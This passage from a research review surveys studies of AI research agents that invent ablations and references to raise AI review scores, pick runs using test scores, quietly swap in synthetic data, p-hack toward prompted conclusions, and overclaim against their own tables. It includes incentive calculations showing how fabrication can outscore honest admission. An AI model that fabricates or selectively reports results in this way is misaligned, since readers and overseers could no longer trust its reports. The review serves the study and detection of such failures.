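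Comparisons within a single audit are much safer. ResearchArena gave its three agents the same fields and guidelines and applied the same definition to all three, so the gap between Codex and Kimi Code is very likely real. Ravideshik and Kejriwal went further in one respect by running four systems on the same 15 research proposals. A study that combined shared proposals with checks of the code and logs could compare fabrication rates across systems directly.

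None of the models named in these audits is current. The results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini are now historical. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and K2.5 are more recent, but their developers have since released successors. Tang and colleagues do not name the models behind FARS's agents, and FARS wrote its papers before the reviews began in March 2026.

Claude Code invented results in 80% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while mismatches appeared in 31% of papers with Opus 4.6. Improvement is plausible, but the tasks, definitions and checkers all changed along with the model. Running a newer model on the same ten tasks, with the same judges, would be a fairer test.

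## Does rewarding a good review encourage fabrication?

When a reviewer wants evidence that an agent doesn't have and can't produce, inventing it may be the easiest way to get a better score. The audits described so far counted invented results in finished papers, so they cannot show whether a review prompted the invention. One team of developers did see their system invent results in response to reviews while it was revising papers. It is much less clear whether training on review scores has the same effect.

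### The invented ablations

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to work like a new research student. It starts with a published paper and its code, looks for a limitation, and tries changes to the method until one beats the original. It then runs ablations and passes summaries of the results to a writing agent, which drafts a paper about the new method.

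The writing agent revises the paper in three rounds. Part of the feedback comes from AI reviewers that use GPT-4o and follow the review format of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. These reviewers receive the paper but not the code or the result files. The experiments have ended by then, and the workflow has no step for requesting more.

Miyai and colleagues report that, during development, an AI reviewer commented that a paper lacked thorough ablation studies. The writing agent often responded to comments like this by describing ablations that had not been run, and the review score went up. They don't report how often the agent fabricated results or how much the score rose, so their account shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

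Miyai and colleagues tried two remedies. They explicitly told the writing agent not to invent data or results if the feedback asked for a new experiment, or for a comparison or analysis that its information could not support. They also gave it a better record of the real experiments, with a structured summary of each setting and its outcome. The better record proved particularly important, because the agent still tended to invent results despite the instruction unless it also had enough correct ones. The researchers don't report a controlled comparison of the two remedies.

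The second remedy probably helps because an agent with a full record can often answer a request for ablations from real runs. With only the ban, it has to leave the comment unanswered even though its other instructions require it to act on feedback. Even a full record cannot help if the reviewer asks for an experiment that nobody ran.

Fabrication continued even with both remedies in place. Miyai and colleagues checked the three papers they released against the code and results, and found that at least two described experiments that never took place. The fabrications did not affect the main results. They tended to appear in the ablations and analysis, where a human reader could easily miss them.

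The agent also invented references during revision, sometimes adding them to its bibliography or creating a new bibliography file and citing from that. The developers then made it fetch any new reference from Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and told it to cite only from the verified file. None of the three released papers cited a non-existent work. This remedy may have worked better because the agent could get a real reference when it needed one, but had no way to get a real ablation.

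A high review score was a poor guide to which papers were accurate. The system wrote 18 papers, six for each of three starting papers, and a separate AI reviewer called DeepReviewer scored them. In one set of six, the researchers chose a paper that scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.5 but, on inspection, contained more false numbers and claims. This comparison covers only a handful of papers. DeepReviewer had not supplied the comments used in revision, so the agent had not been revising to please that reviewer.

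### Why an admitted gap loses

Revision can favour fabrication. Suppose a reviewer who sees only the manuscript scores it out of ten and asks for an ablation that removes one component of the method. The agent can respond in three ways.

| Response | What the reviewer sees | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Admit that nobody ran the ablation | A stated limitation | 5 |
| Run it, and the component matters | A table that supports the method | 6 |
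| Run it, and the component doesn't matter | A table that weakens the method | 4.5 |
| Invent it | A table that supports the method | 6 |

If the two real outcomes are equally likely, running the ablation earns 5.25 on average. Inventing the result earns 6 unless the reviewer notices. If the reviewer notices with probability q and then gives the paper a 1, the expected score for inventing is 6(1 − q) + q, or 6 − 5q. This is higher than the score for admitting the gap if q is below 20%, and higher than the average for running the ablation if q is below 15%.

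A reviewer who sees only the manuscript can detect an invented table if it looks implausible or contradicts something else in the paper, but a competent writing agent can avoid both problems. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLM reviewers accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82%, although its abstract in the ACL Anthology gives the maximum as 18%.

Repeated revision makes the problem worse even if the agent ignores its score. Suppose it invents the ablation 20% of the time when asked, and otherwise admits the gap. Each time it admits the gap, the next review asks for the ablation again, until the agent invents a table that satisfies the reviewer and stays in every later draft. The probability that the paper contains the invented table is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, after three rounds and about 67% after five. If the system writes two drafts in each round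 and keeps the one with the higher score, the probability after three rounds is about 74%.

These numbers depend on the reviewer giving little credit for honesty. If honestly reporting a limitation also scored 6, or if the reviewer had the logs and could check the table, the agent would gain nothing by fabricating results.

An agent can also raise its score without inventing a whole experiment. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI review scores rose more often than they fell when language models rewrote existing papers, although much of the added material was things like interpretations the findings did not support.

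### Training on review scores

Unlike revision, training on review scores could make fabrication a lasting habit. The experiment that comes closest to testing this is in *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the paper-writing model of the same name mentioned earlier. The team first trained a reviewer model, CycleReviewer, on reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. They then gave CycleResearcher the reference lists of recent papers and had it write three papers from each list. CycleReviewer scored all three, and the team trained CycleResearcher to write papers more like the highest-scoring one and less like the lowest-scoring one. They repeated the process with the updated model.

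CycleResearcher did not run any experiments. Weng and colleagues disclose that they required it to make up the results to save time. The reward could therefore depend on how convincing the results looked, but not on whether they were true. The experiment also cannot show whether training increased fabrication, because the model was instructed to invent its results both before and after training.

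The study shows how much a review score can rise without any new evidence. The average rose from 5.12 to 5.36 after this stage of training. Selection had a much larger effect: when the researchers generated 100 papers and kept the best, the average rose to 7.02, compared with the 5.69 that CycleReviewer gave to accepted human papers.

Human experts disagreed with CycleReviewer, which had placed the selected CycleResearcher papers well above accepted human work. Three experts read ten of these papers, each chosen as the best of 100, and gave them an average score of 4.8, well below the 6.4 that accepted ICLR papers had averaged with their own human reviewers. Different people scored the two groups, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but we would expect this kind of disagreement if selection had partly exploited CycleReviewer's mistakes.

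The same training method could teach fabrication to an agent that does run experiments. Suppose again that 20% of its drafts contain an invented ablation, and that these always score higher than honest drafts. In a group of three, the winner contains an invented ablation unless all three drafts are honest, so it contains one 49% of the time. The loser contains one only if all three do, which happens 0.8% of the time. About 48% of the training pairs would therefore reward an invented ablation over an honest draft, and none would do the reverse. In practice many other things affect a score, so the effect would be weaker, but training would still favour invention unless the developers added a separate reward for honesty.

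The argument that rewarding good reviews encourages fabrication rests on reasoning about incentives, not on measurement. A brief search found no study that trained a research or writing agent on review scores or rubrics and measured its honesty before and after. Researchers could test the argument directly by training one copy of a model on review scores and another on a reward that ignores them. They would then give both copies the same experiments, including some that cannot run, and count the results each invents.

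*RebuttalAgent* (2026) describes a model trained on real exchanges between reviewers and authors to write persuasive replies to reviewers. Its developers removed every comment that called for a new experiment, partly to prevent the model from fabricating data. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show what the model would do if a reviewer asked for an experiment.

Reward hacking might also spread between settings. A model that learned to game coding tests might invent results in a paper, or a model trained to please reviewers might become less honest in other work. None of the studies described here tests either possibility, so they don't show whether the habit would spread.

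### When the agent can run the experiment

Asking an agent for more evidence can also lead it to gather more. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 30 papers submitted to ICLR and their code. Of these papers, 25 had been rejected and five were borderline acceptances. The agent could edit the code, run new experiments and rewrite the paper over five rounds. It was instructed to record a criticism as unresolved if answering it would have meant replacing the paper's central contribution.

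The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution (85%), such as missing baselines, weak evidence or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying idea. Agents given a new review each round improved their papers much more than agents given the same general instruction to criticise their own work, although both could run experiments. The full process took about nine hours on one GPU and cost about $65 per paper, so real revisions are affordable for experiments of this size.

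Vats and colleagues' reviewer gave the original papers an average score of 5.37 and the best revision of each paper an average of 6.53. Choosing the best of five scores exaggerates the improvement. For the ten papers whose scores they list in full, the average rises from 5.3 to 6.6 with the best revision but only to 5.8 with the last one.

The larger problem is that the reviewer saw only the manuscripts, so an invented baseline could have satisfied it as well as a real one. The agent also saw the score for its previous version. A second AI reviewer, which played no part in the revisions, also gave higher scores to the later versions, and Vats and colleagues take this as a sign of real improvement. This is some evidence that the agent was not just exploiting one reviewer's quirks, but a second reader of the same manuscripts could also miss invented results. Vats and colleagues checked that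 the papers their reviewer cited against the agent's work were real, but they report no similar check of the results the agent added.

Language models that can run code may still fabricate data when they revise papers. In *Can AI Revise Research Papers with Human Review Feedback?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to update the text and experiments of papers in response to human reviews. The models' versions beat the human authors' final versions less than 10% of the time, and the problems included "potential data fabrication".

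A check inside the system can catch some fabrication before a reviewer sees the paper. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a main agent delegated work to subagents and was told to double-check their reports. The researchers found five instances of subagents hallucinating or misrepresenting results. The main agent had caught all five and kept them out of the final draft.

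## Do agents p-hack or report only their best runs?

An agent can run every experiment it describes, copy every number correctly, and still mislead readers by choosing which results to report. In two well-known research systems, the step that picks the best attempt can see the test scores and favours attempts with high scores. When the prompt asks for a compelling finding, agents that analyse data for economists and social scientists often report significant effects where none exist. There is less evidence about what they do under a neutral prompt, and it is somewhat more reassuring.

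### How much the best run exaggerates

Suppose an agent tests a change to a training method, and the change has no effect on accuracy. Accuracy still varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points around the baseline's true mean, so a single run shows no gain on average. If the agent runs the method n times and reports only the best run, the average reported gain is 0.5 points times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

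| Runs | Expected maximum (standard deviations) | Average apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

The best of ten runs therefore looks about 0.77 points better than average, and has an 82% chance of looking at least half a point better. Most of this false gain comes from the first few runs, so an agent can produce a publishable improvement without a large search.

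Picking a winner is still reasonable when the candidates really differ. Suppose the agent tries ten changes whose true effects average zero and, like the noise in their scores, have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On average, the top scorer will appear about 1.09 points better than the baseline, and half of that gain will be real. The agent should then rerun the winner and report the new score rather than the original, because picking the highest score favors lucky runs.

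Machine-learning researchers usually get the same protection by splitting their data. They fit a model on the training set, choose between versions on the validation set, and use the test set once at the end. If the test scores influence the choice, the reported score is too high on average. Rerunning the chosen version with a new seed removes only part of the excess, because that version may happen to suit those particular test examples.

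In one example from *InnovationEval* (Owen, 2026), little of the claimed gain remained after Owen removed selection that was out of scope.

### Two systems that choose on test scores

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, checked whether research systems use test-set results to choose which run to report. They studied The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, an open-source system built to assist human researchers. They invented a task so that no model would have seen it in training. A program has to accept or reject strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

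Both systems try several versions of an experiment and use an internal score to decide which one to build on or report. Luo and colleagues picked five attempts from each of 20 projects so that the attempts ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance. They then reversed the test scores, so the attempt with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same attempt before and after the reversal.

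| Attempt the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the worst attempt with the original scores, but it chose that attempt almost half the time when that attempt had the best test score. Agent Laboratory also chose the worst attempt more often in that case, but the increase was smaller.

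Each percentage comes from 200 trials, but these were ten repeats on each of 20 projects, so there were fewer than 200 independent cases. The reversed scores are also artificial. A researcher who saw excellent validation scores but terrible test scores might suspect a bug and reasonably avoid that attempt. That could explain why the systems abandoned the best attempt, but it is a poor reason to prefer the worst one. The experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but it does not measure how many points this adds to the results in a typical paper.

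This selection happens while the system runs, so developers could remove much of it by hiding the test scores from the selection step. They would also have to stop the agent's code from printing those scores into the logs that this step reads.

### Easy datasets, substitute data and odd metrics

Luo and colleagues ran three other tests and found more carelessness than cherry-picking. For the first, they built 20 versions of the task, from very easy to very hard, and gave them random names in a random order. Each system had to choose four for its evaluation. It could see the best previous score on each but not the difficulty.

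Agent Laboratory chose the first four options on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and in 79.6% of 927 runs when the prompt left out the previous scores. Because the order was random, this didn't favour easy or hard versions.

The AI Scientist-v2 favoured easy versions when it saw the previous scores. The easiest fifth made up 47.1% of its choices then, compared with 18.0% when it didn't see the scores. It made these choices while planning, before it had any results of its own, so it was not dropping datasets on which its method had failed. The preference would make the reported accuracy look high, but not necessarily the gain, because a high previous score leaves less room for improvement.

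Luo and colleagues next tested for data leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the program had seen the test labels.

Some scores exceeded the limit because the systems had changed the data, not because they had looked at the answers. In one of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs, the system scored 71% against a limit of 70% after evaluating on only part of the dataset. In another, it made its own synthetic dataset, according to its logs for faster training or prototyping. It didn't disclose the change in either paper. The AI Scientist-v2 used partial or synthetic data in five of its 20 runs and scored 100% in three of them. It sometimes left this out of its papers.

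The scores from these runs were actually computed, unlike those in the invented tables described earlier. A reader would still be badly misled, because the paper reports performance on a dataset that the system didn't use or used only in part.

In the last of the three tests, the systems had two equally valid measures of accuracy to choose from. One gave more weight to strings with many different shapes, and the other to strings with many different colours. Luo and colleagues flipped selected labels to make one measure or the other come out lower, then checked whether the systems reported only the higher one.

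Which measures Agent Laboratory reported depended mostly on their order in the prompt. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist-v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 others it reported neither and used something else, such as its training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but replacing the specified measures still makes an agent's results hard to compare with anyone else's.

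### What a checker can see

A reader who has only the finished paper has little chance of spotting any of this. Luo and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for each of the four problems in 200 projects, half of which had the problem. With the paper alone it was right 51.4% of the time, about as good as tossing a coin. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time. (Liu and colleagues' slightly different figures, 53.7% and 81.5%, probably come from another version of this audit.)

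Accuracy in detecting selection on test scores rose from 53.5% to 70.0%, and accuracy in detecting data leakage rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers had to edit the projects to add examples, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

Even with access to all the files, the checker raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given problem, only about 22% of the checker's alarms would be correct. A person would still have to investigate each alarm, but could use the logs to do so.

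Shah presented the work at a research-integrity conference in Vancouver in May 2026. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in *Science*, he said that the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected, and that they ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. The 2025 paper's closest finding to the fabrication claim is the undisclosed use of synthetic data, so "fabricated" is stronger than the paper's own wording.

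The developers did not dispute the findings. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that they were "worth taking seriously". He added that such systems already carry disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, one of the developers of The AI Scientist-v2, said that his team does not advocate publishing the system's output as it stands. Both replies make the user responsible for catching the problem, but NDTV notes that researchers under pressure to publish may not check every step. The problem is also difficult to catch by reading only the paper, and Shah said that finding the problems took a lot of sleuthing.

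Luo and colleagues tested two systems using models that are now out of date, so current systems may have different rates. However, a newer model would not by itself fix a selection step that has access to the test scores.

### Significant results from data with no effect

In the social sciences, an agent usually analyses data somebody else collected. It chooses which people to include, how to measure the outcome and which other factors to adjust for. Each choice gives it another chance at a significant result.

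*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) shows how much the choice of model and prompt can affect results when researchers use a language model to label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination produced a false positive. This figure measures how often someone determined to find an effect could do so, not how often researchers who pick one model and one prompt in advance would be wrong.

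In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analysis chosen in advance would be significant about 5% of the time. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol reported one 88% of the time.

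By the multiple-testing formula given earlier, reaching 54% would take about 15 independent tests, and reaching 88% would take about 41. The agents' tests were probably not independent, so these figures only roughly indicate how much searching the results imply and are not a count of the tests the agents ran.

Some agents applied a stricter significance threshold to correct for their own searching. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not make the results valid, because the agents had decided which tests to count after looking at the data.

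The prompt in this experiment rewards a search, so the rates are weak evidence about an agent asked only to estimate an effect. In February 2026, Asher and colleagues tested whether coding agents p-hack and how much the wording of the request matters. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) summarises that work and a similar study. Standard prompts, and prompts that merely suggested a direction, shifted the estimates only modestly. Prompts designed to get around the agents' safeguards led them to inflate their estimates much as a p-hacker would.

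Alizadeh et al. (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, also found little clear change when they compared biased with default runs of two coding agents. Neither agent searched through more statistical models when biased. One fitted an average of 43 per biased run and 55 per default run, and the other fitted 14 and 18. The share of models with a significant positive result rose for one agent and fell for the other. Each condition had only 20 runs, so the increase in one agent's favourable verdicts on the hypothesis, from 2 to 5, could easily be chance but could also be real.

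A request that sounds like ordinary scientific practice can still cause problems. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a test in which two agents, Claude Code and Codex, had to reproduce published analyses. A second prompt encouraged them to try other defensible approaches and prefer results close to the published ones. With that prompt, Codex's accuracy on individual tasks rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, while Claude Code's barely changed (93.4% to 94.1%).

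The higher score is not clearly an improvement, because accuracy was measured against the published result. Both agents had also correctly judged that an analysis could not be completed, but under the second prompt they abandoned that judgement and filled the gaps with plausible but wrong output that drew on numbers from the published paper. A well-meaning researcher who mentions the expected answer could cause the same effect without noticing.

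### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Miao and colleagues tested a subtler pressure by telling agents what to believe without asking for any particular result. One agent might be told that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and another that it does not. Both received the same survey data and instruction to analyse it rigorously. Other pairs studied coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

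Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds. It could use everything it had learned so far to plan the next round. At the end it chose one of its 100 models to report. There were 20 agents for each belief on each question, for a total of 160 reports.

The agents tended to report what they had been told to believe. On immigration, the average estimates of the two camps of agents differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. The two camps' Z statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error, with values beyond about 2 in either direction counted as statistically significant) differed by 5.7 among agents, far more than the 0.6 among humans.

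Miao and colleagues also shuffled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes. The camps still differed by 0.008, two-fifths of the gap in the real data. Because the shuffled data contained no effect, this difference must have come from the agents' choices.

In the logs, the pro- and anti-immigration agents got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as each agent decided what to try next, and the final choice widened the gap. For example, one agent from each side found a small negative association between immigration and welfare support in a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated this as evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result and adjusted for them. Reporting a simple regression and adjusting for such differences are both common practice, so the bias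 is hard to see in any single step.

Reviewers also had difficulty detecting it in the final reports. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the gaps above come only from those 137. Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics read 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%). The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so a pass was not a very firm verdict. They read a structured summary of each analysis, much like the one a published paper provides, and had no list of the 99 models that the agent had left out.

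An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Someone who wanted a particular conclusion could run 100 analyses for $168 and publish the one they liked best.

### Measuring the choices an agent made

If many analyses are defensible, a reader needs to know how unusual the reported one is. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value (multiverse value), the share of plausible analyses of the same data whose results would match the published one or go further in the same direction. They estimate it with Agentic Bootstrap, a method that uses AI agents to sample many plausible analyses and log each result, then compares the published result with them. If 6 of 200 sampled analyses give an effect at least as large as the published one, m is 0.03.

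The m-value measures how often other reasonable analysis choices would produce such a result from the same data, whereas a p-value measures how often chance in the data would produce it under a fixed analysis. A result can have a p-value of 0.001 and still depend on a combination of choices that hardly anyone else would make.

When Miao and colleagues applied the method to the human teams' immigration analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05 and 1.8% had one below 0.01. We would expect about 5% and 1% if the teams had made their choices in the same way as the sampling agents. The excess could mean that some teams selected their results, or that people consider options the agents don't.

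A result with a low m-value can still be correct. If most analysts forget an important adjustment, the result from the one who remembers it will look extreme. The estimate also depends on which agents do the sampling. The method seems most useful for flagging conclusions that depend heavily on the analyst's choices.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a way to correct the p-value itself, which works because an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. After the agent finishes, they reset it and give it the same prompt with random subsets of the data. They also run the original analysis code on each subset to see where that analysis would have looked as good as it did the first time. If the agent chooses the analysis mainly on those favourable subsets, its choice depended on the result.

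The correction multiplies the reported p-value by λ, which is how often the agent chooses the analysis on favourable subsets divided by how often it chooses it overall. By Bayes' rule, the result is the probability of a p-value this small given that the agent chose this analysis. Suppose the agent chooses the analysis on 30% of all subsets but 60% of the favourable ones. Then λ is 2, and a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate down to nearly 5%.

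The method gave mixed results on real data. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same analysis throughout. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its searching, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's assurance that it has not searched for a result is therefore weak evidence.

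Replaying an agent requires many extra runs, and it works only if the agent behaves consistently enough for its choices to have stable probabilities. Fixing the whole analysis in advance would avoid the problem but give up much of the flexibility that makes agents useful. Replay also can't detect what the user did. If a researcher sees a null result, rewords the prompt and tries again, the replay starts from the final prompt and misses the earlier attempt.

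## Do agents claim more than their data show?

Agents often claim more than their data show, usually without inventing anything. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, eight combinations of model and harness each attempted 100 tasks based on published science. A judging agent compared the 800 reports with the code, data and logs behind them. It found exaggerated findings or hidden negative results in 78.1% of the projects, and conclusions that the experiment did not support in 77.5%. It found invented results less often, in 3 of 100 projects with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and in 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max, the worst performer on this measure.

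The judge was strict, recording an average of about 16 problems per project, so the 78.1% probably includes many mild exaggerations. On a sample of 50 projects it agreed fairly well with human experts (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but Fei and colleagues don't report the agreement on overclaiming separately.

A paper can overclaim even when all its numbers are true. Suppose an agent adds a component to an image classifier, and accuracy on one dataset rises from 71% to 73% with every seed. The agent could write that the component improves image classifiers in general, after testing it on only one dataset. It could write that the component works by filtering out noise, although no experiment varied the noise. Or it could have generated the images itself and added exactly the kind of noise that the component removes, guaranteeing the improvement. Companies can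 overclaim in the same ways when they announce results.

### A general claim against its own table

*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) describes an agent that defended a general claim its own results contradicted. The agent was working with a simulated light sensor buried in ice, which records a burst of photons when a muon or an electron passes. It had to find out whether the photons' arrival times reveal which particle passed. It simulated particles passing 10, 20 and 25 metres from the sensor, with 50 events per run.

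One useful measure is early light, the share of an event's photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. Muons produce more of it because light from one short stretch of a muon's track reaches the sensor almost at once. An electron sets off a shower of particles whose light arrives over about ten nanoseconds. Another possible measure is the spread (standard deviation) of the arrival times, which is larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres but nearly the same for both particles at 10 metres.

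Eulig had planted a false statement in the prompt, that electrons produce more early light. The agent tested this and rejected it, but then chose the light's time spread as its main measure. It said the muon's path creates a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds and presented the measure as working at every distance. If that explanation were right, the particles should be easiest to tell apart at 10 metres. But the agent's own figures for that distance were 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons, a difference of only 0.21 nanoseconds.

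The agent also dismissed early light as inconsistent, although its table showed more of it for muons at all three distances.

| Distance | Early light, muons | Early light, electrons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 36.5% | 17.0% |
| 20 m | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| 25 m | 36.3% | 33.8% |

The agent could reasonably have doubted the last row, because the sensor detects only about four photons per event at 25 metres, but it had little reason to doubt the other two.

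Eulig checked the agent's explanation by pooling many runs and removing the latest-arriving 5% of photons from each event. If the muon's path caused the spread, removing these photons should have changed it little. At 10 metres, the average spread for muons fell from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds, so most of the spread came from a few late photons.

Three other agents, free to choose any measure, made a different mistake. They counted the photons in the first 20–25% of each event's time range, and at 10 metres this share was higher for electrons (92%) than for muons (69%). The agents concluded that electron light has a sharper leading edge. But electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so they were more likely to include a very late one. A very late photon lengthens the time range, so most of the others fall within its first quarter. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the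 same data show more early light from muons. The agents reported that their measure became less effective with distance, but they were wrong about why it worked.

Eulig counted four such cases in 20 runs with Opus 4.6 and three in eight runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. In five of the Opus runs the prompt supplied the early-light measure, and all five agents used it correctly, so the four cases came from the other 15 runs. Eulig coded the cases alone, used a single simulation, and claims only that the failure exists. In one debatable Gemini case, the agent called the spread a robust sign of a muon even though its own run at 25 metres showed the reverse. Pooled data from many runs show that the agent was right about the direction of the effect at that distance, though it was wrong to dismiss its own evidence.

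When a prompt required agents to list what could be wrong with their conclusions, none of the five Opus agents made this kind of error, but both Gemini agents did. However, four of the five Opus agents had stopped using arrival times as their main measure, mostly to count photons instead, and offered no explanation that could be wrong.

Eulig suggests using an agent's explanation to predict what would happen under conditions the agent did not cite as support, then running an experiment to check the prediction. This test would have flagged four of the seven cases. The three agents with the stretched time range would have passed, and catching them required someone who already knew the better measure.

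### When the setup decides the result

An agent without suitable data may write a simulation and draw conclusions from it, but the results may only repeat the agent's assumptions. In one of Fei and colleagues' cases, an agent running GLM-5.2 studied what keeps small firms from adopting digital technology. It wrote a model with a hand-chosen weight for each barrier, then reported that removing the skills barrier would help most, raising adoption by 3.71 percentage points.

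The agent used a logistic model. In the standard version, a firm adopts with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is a baseline minus the sum of the weights of the barriers the firm faces. Removing a barrier with a small weight β raises p by about β × p(1 − p). At 50% adoption, removing a barrier with a weight of 0.15 raises adoption by about 3.7 percentage points, and removing one with a weight of 0.10 raises it by about 2.5. If every firm faces every barrier, removing the barrier with the largest weight produces the largest gain, so the agent could rank any barrier first by giving it the largest weight.

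The agent tested its ranking by varying the weights by up to 40%, and skills came first 68% of the time. But the starting weights were its own guesses, so the result reflects how far apart those guesses were and can't show whether they were right. The agent's report listed five limitations but not this one. Fei and colleagues also fault the agent for ignoring the prediction error that the original study had measured. That seems harsh, because their benchmark hides the original study's method and findings from the agent.

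An agent can disclose a flaw in its data and still overclaim. Another GLM-5.2 agent examined cross-modal attention, a way for a model to combine text with another kind of data. It built its own dataset, using a formula that capped how much the text could contribute. In its self-review, the agent warned that it might have created data "in which no model could extract much" from the combination, and in its limitations section it said that it had built the dataset itself. It still concluded that cross-modal attention was not essential and that it had refuted the strong version of the hypothesis, although this dataset could not settle the question.

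Fei and colleagues call well-formatted papers without real insight or substance "honest-but-hollow". The description fits this paper, although they classify it as a case of an agent ignoring evidence it had acknowledged.

The most common failure, in 82.5% of projects, was that the agent found a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the paper without fixing it. One agent reported that a simple model predicted a building's heating and cooling load with 22.4% less error than a neural network. The arithmetic was correct, but the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained 7.6% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that over 60% is typical. In its review, the agent called the finding "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with it. A careful reader would find the warning, but someone who read only the abstract would miss it.

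### Results that agents collect and don't use

Agents may overclaim because they pay too little attention to their results as they work. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, using more than 25,000 runs in eight areas, mostly chemistry and materials science. In one task, the agent had to identify metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents, heating the sample and testing its flame colour. The sample was limited, so the agent had to choose experiments that would rule out alternatives.

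The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of transcripts as hypotheses, tests, evidence or changes of belief. In 68% of the transcripts, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53% it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in 71% it never updated a belief. It revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%.

The 68% figure probably overstates the problem, because ignoring an output often does no harm when the next step would be the same either way. The rate was 82% in tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as running a molecular simulation, and 60% in tasks that required agents to form and test hypotheses. An agent may also use a result without mentioning it. The three models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) are now old, and the study examined how they worked on tasks, not what they claimed in papers.

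Researchers can test whether an agent's answer depends on the data by changing the data, without having to interpret the agent's reasoning. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) did this with biological datasets. When the researchers only shuffled or renamed cells and genes, the agents gave the same answer 98% of the time, as often as in reruns of the unchanged task. When the researchers removed the evidence for the expected answer, Claude agents still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. The agents often noticed that the evidence was missing but kept their answer. Many also kept it when the data pointed to a different one.

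A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established biology. But most of the agents that kept their answer never mentioned a conflict, so a reader would assume the answer came from the data.

It is unclear whether a better harness would help. Ríos-García and colleagues think the models themselves have to change, partly because the choice of harness accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in success that their statistical model explained. But they compared only two harnesses, both simple loops of reasoning and tool use, so their result tells us little about a harness built to enforce good habits. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a harness that makes the agent tie every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. In the same study, an agent that only planned its work never explicitly updated a belief. The harness makes conclusions easier to check,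 but not necessarily more accurate.

### Two agents that dropped their best claims

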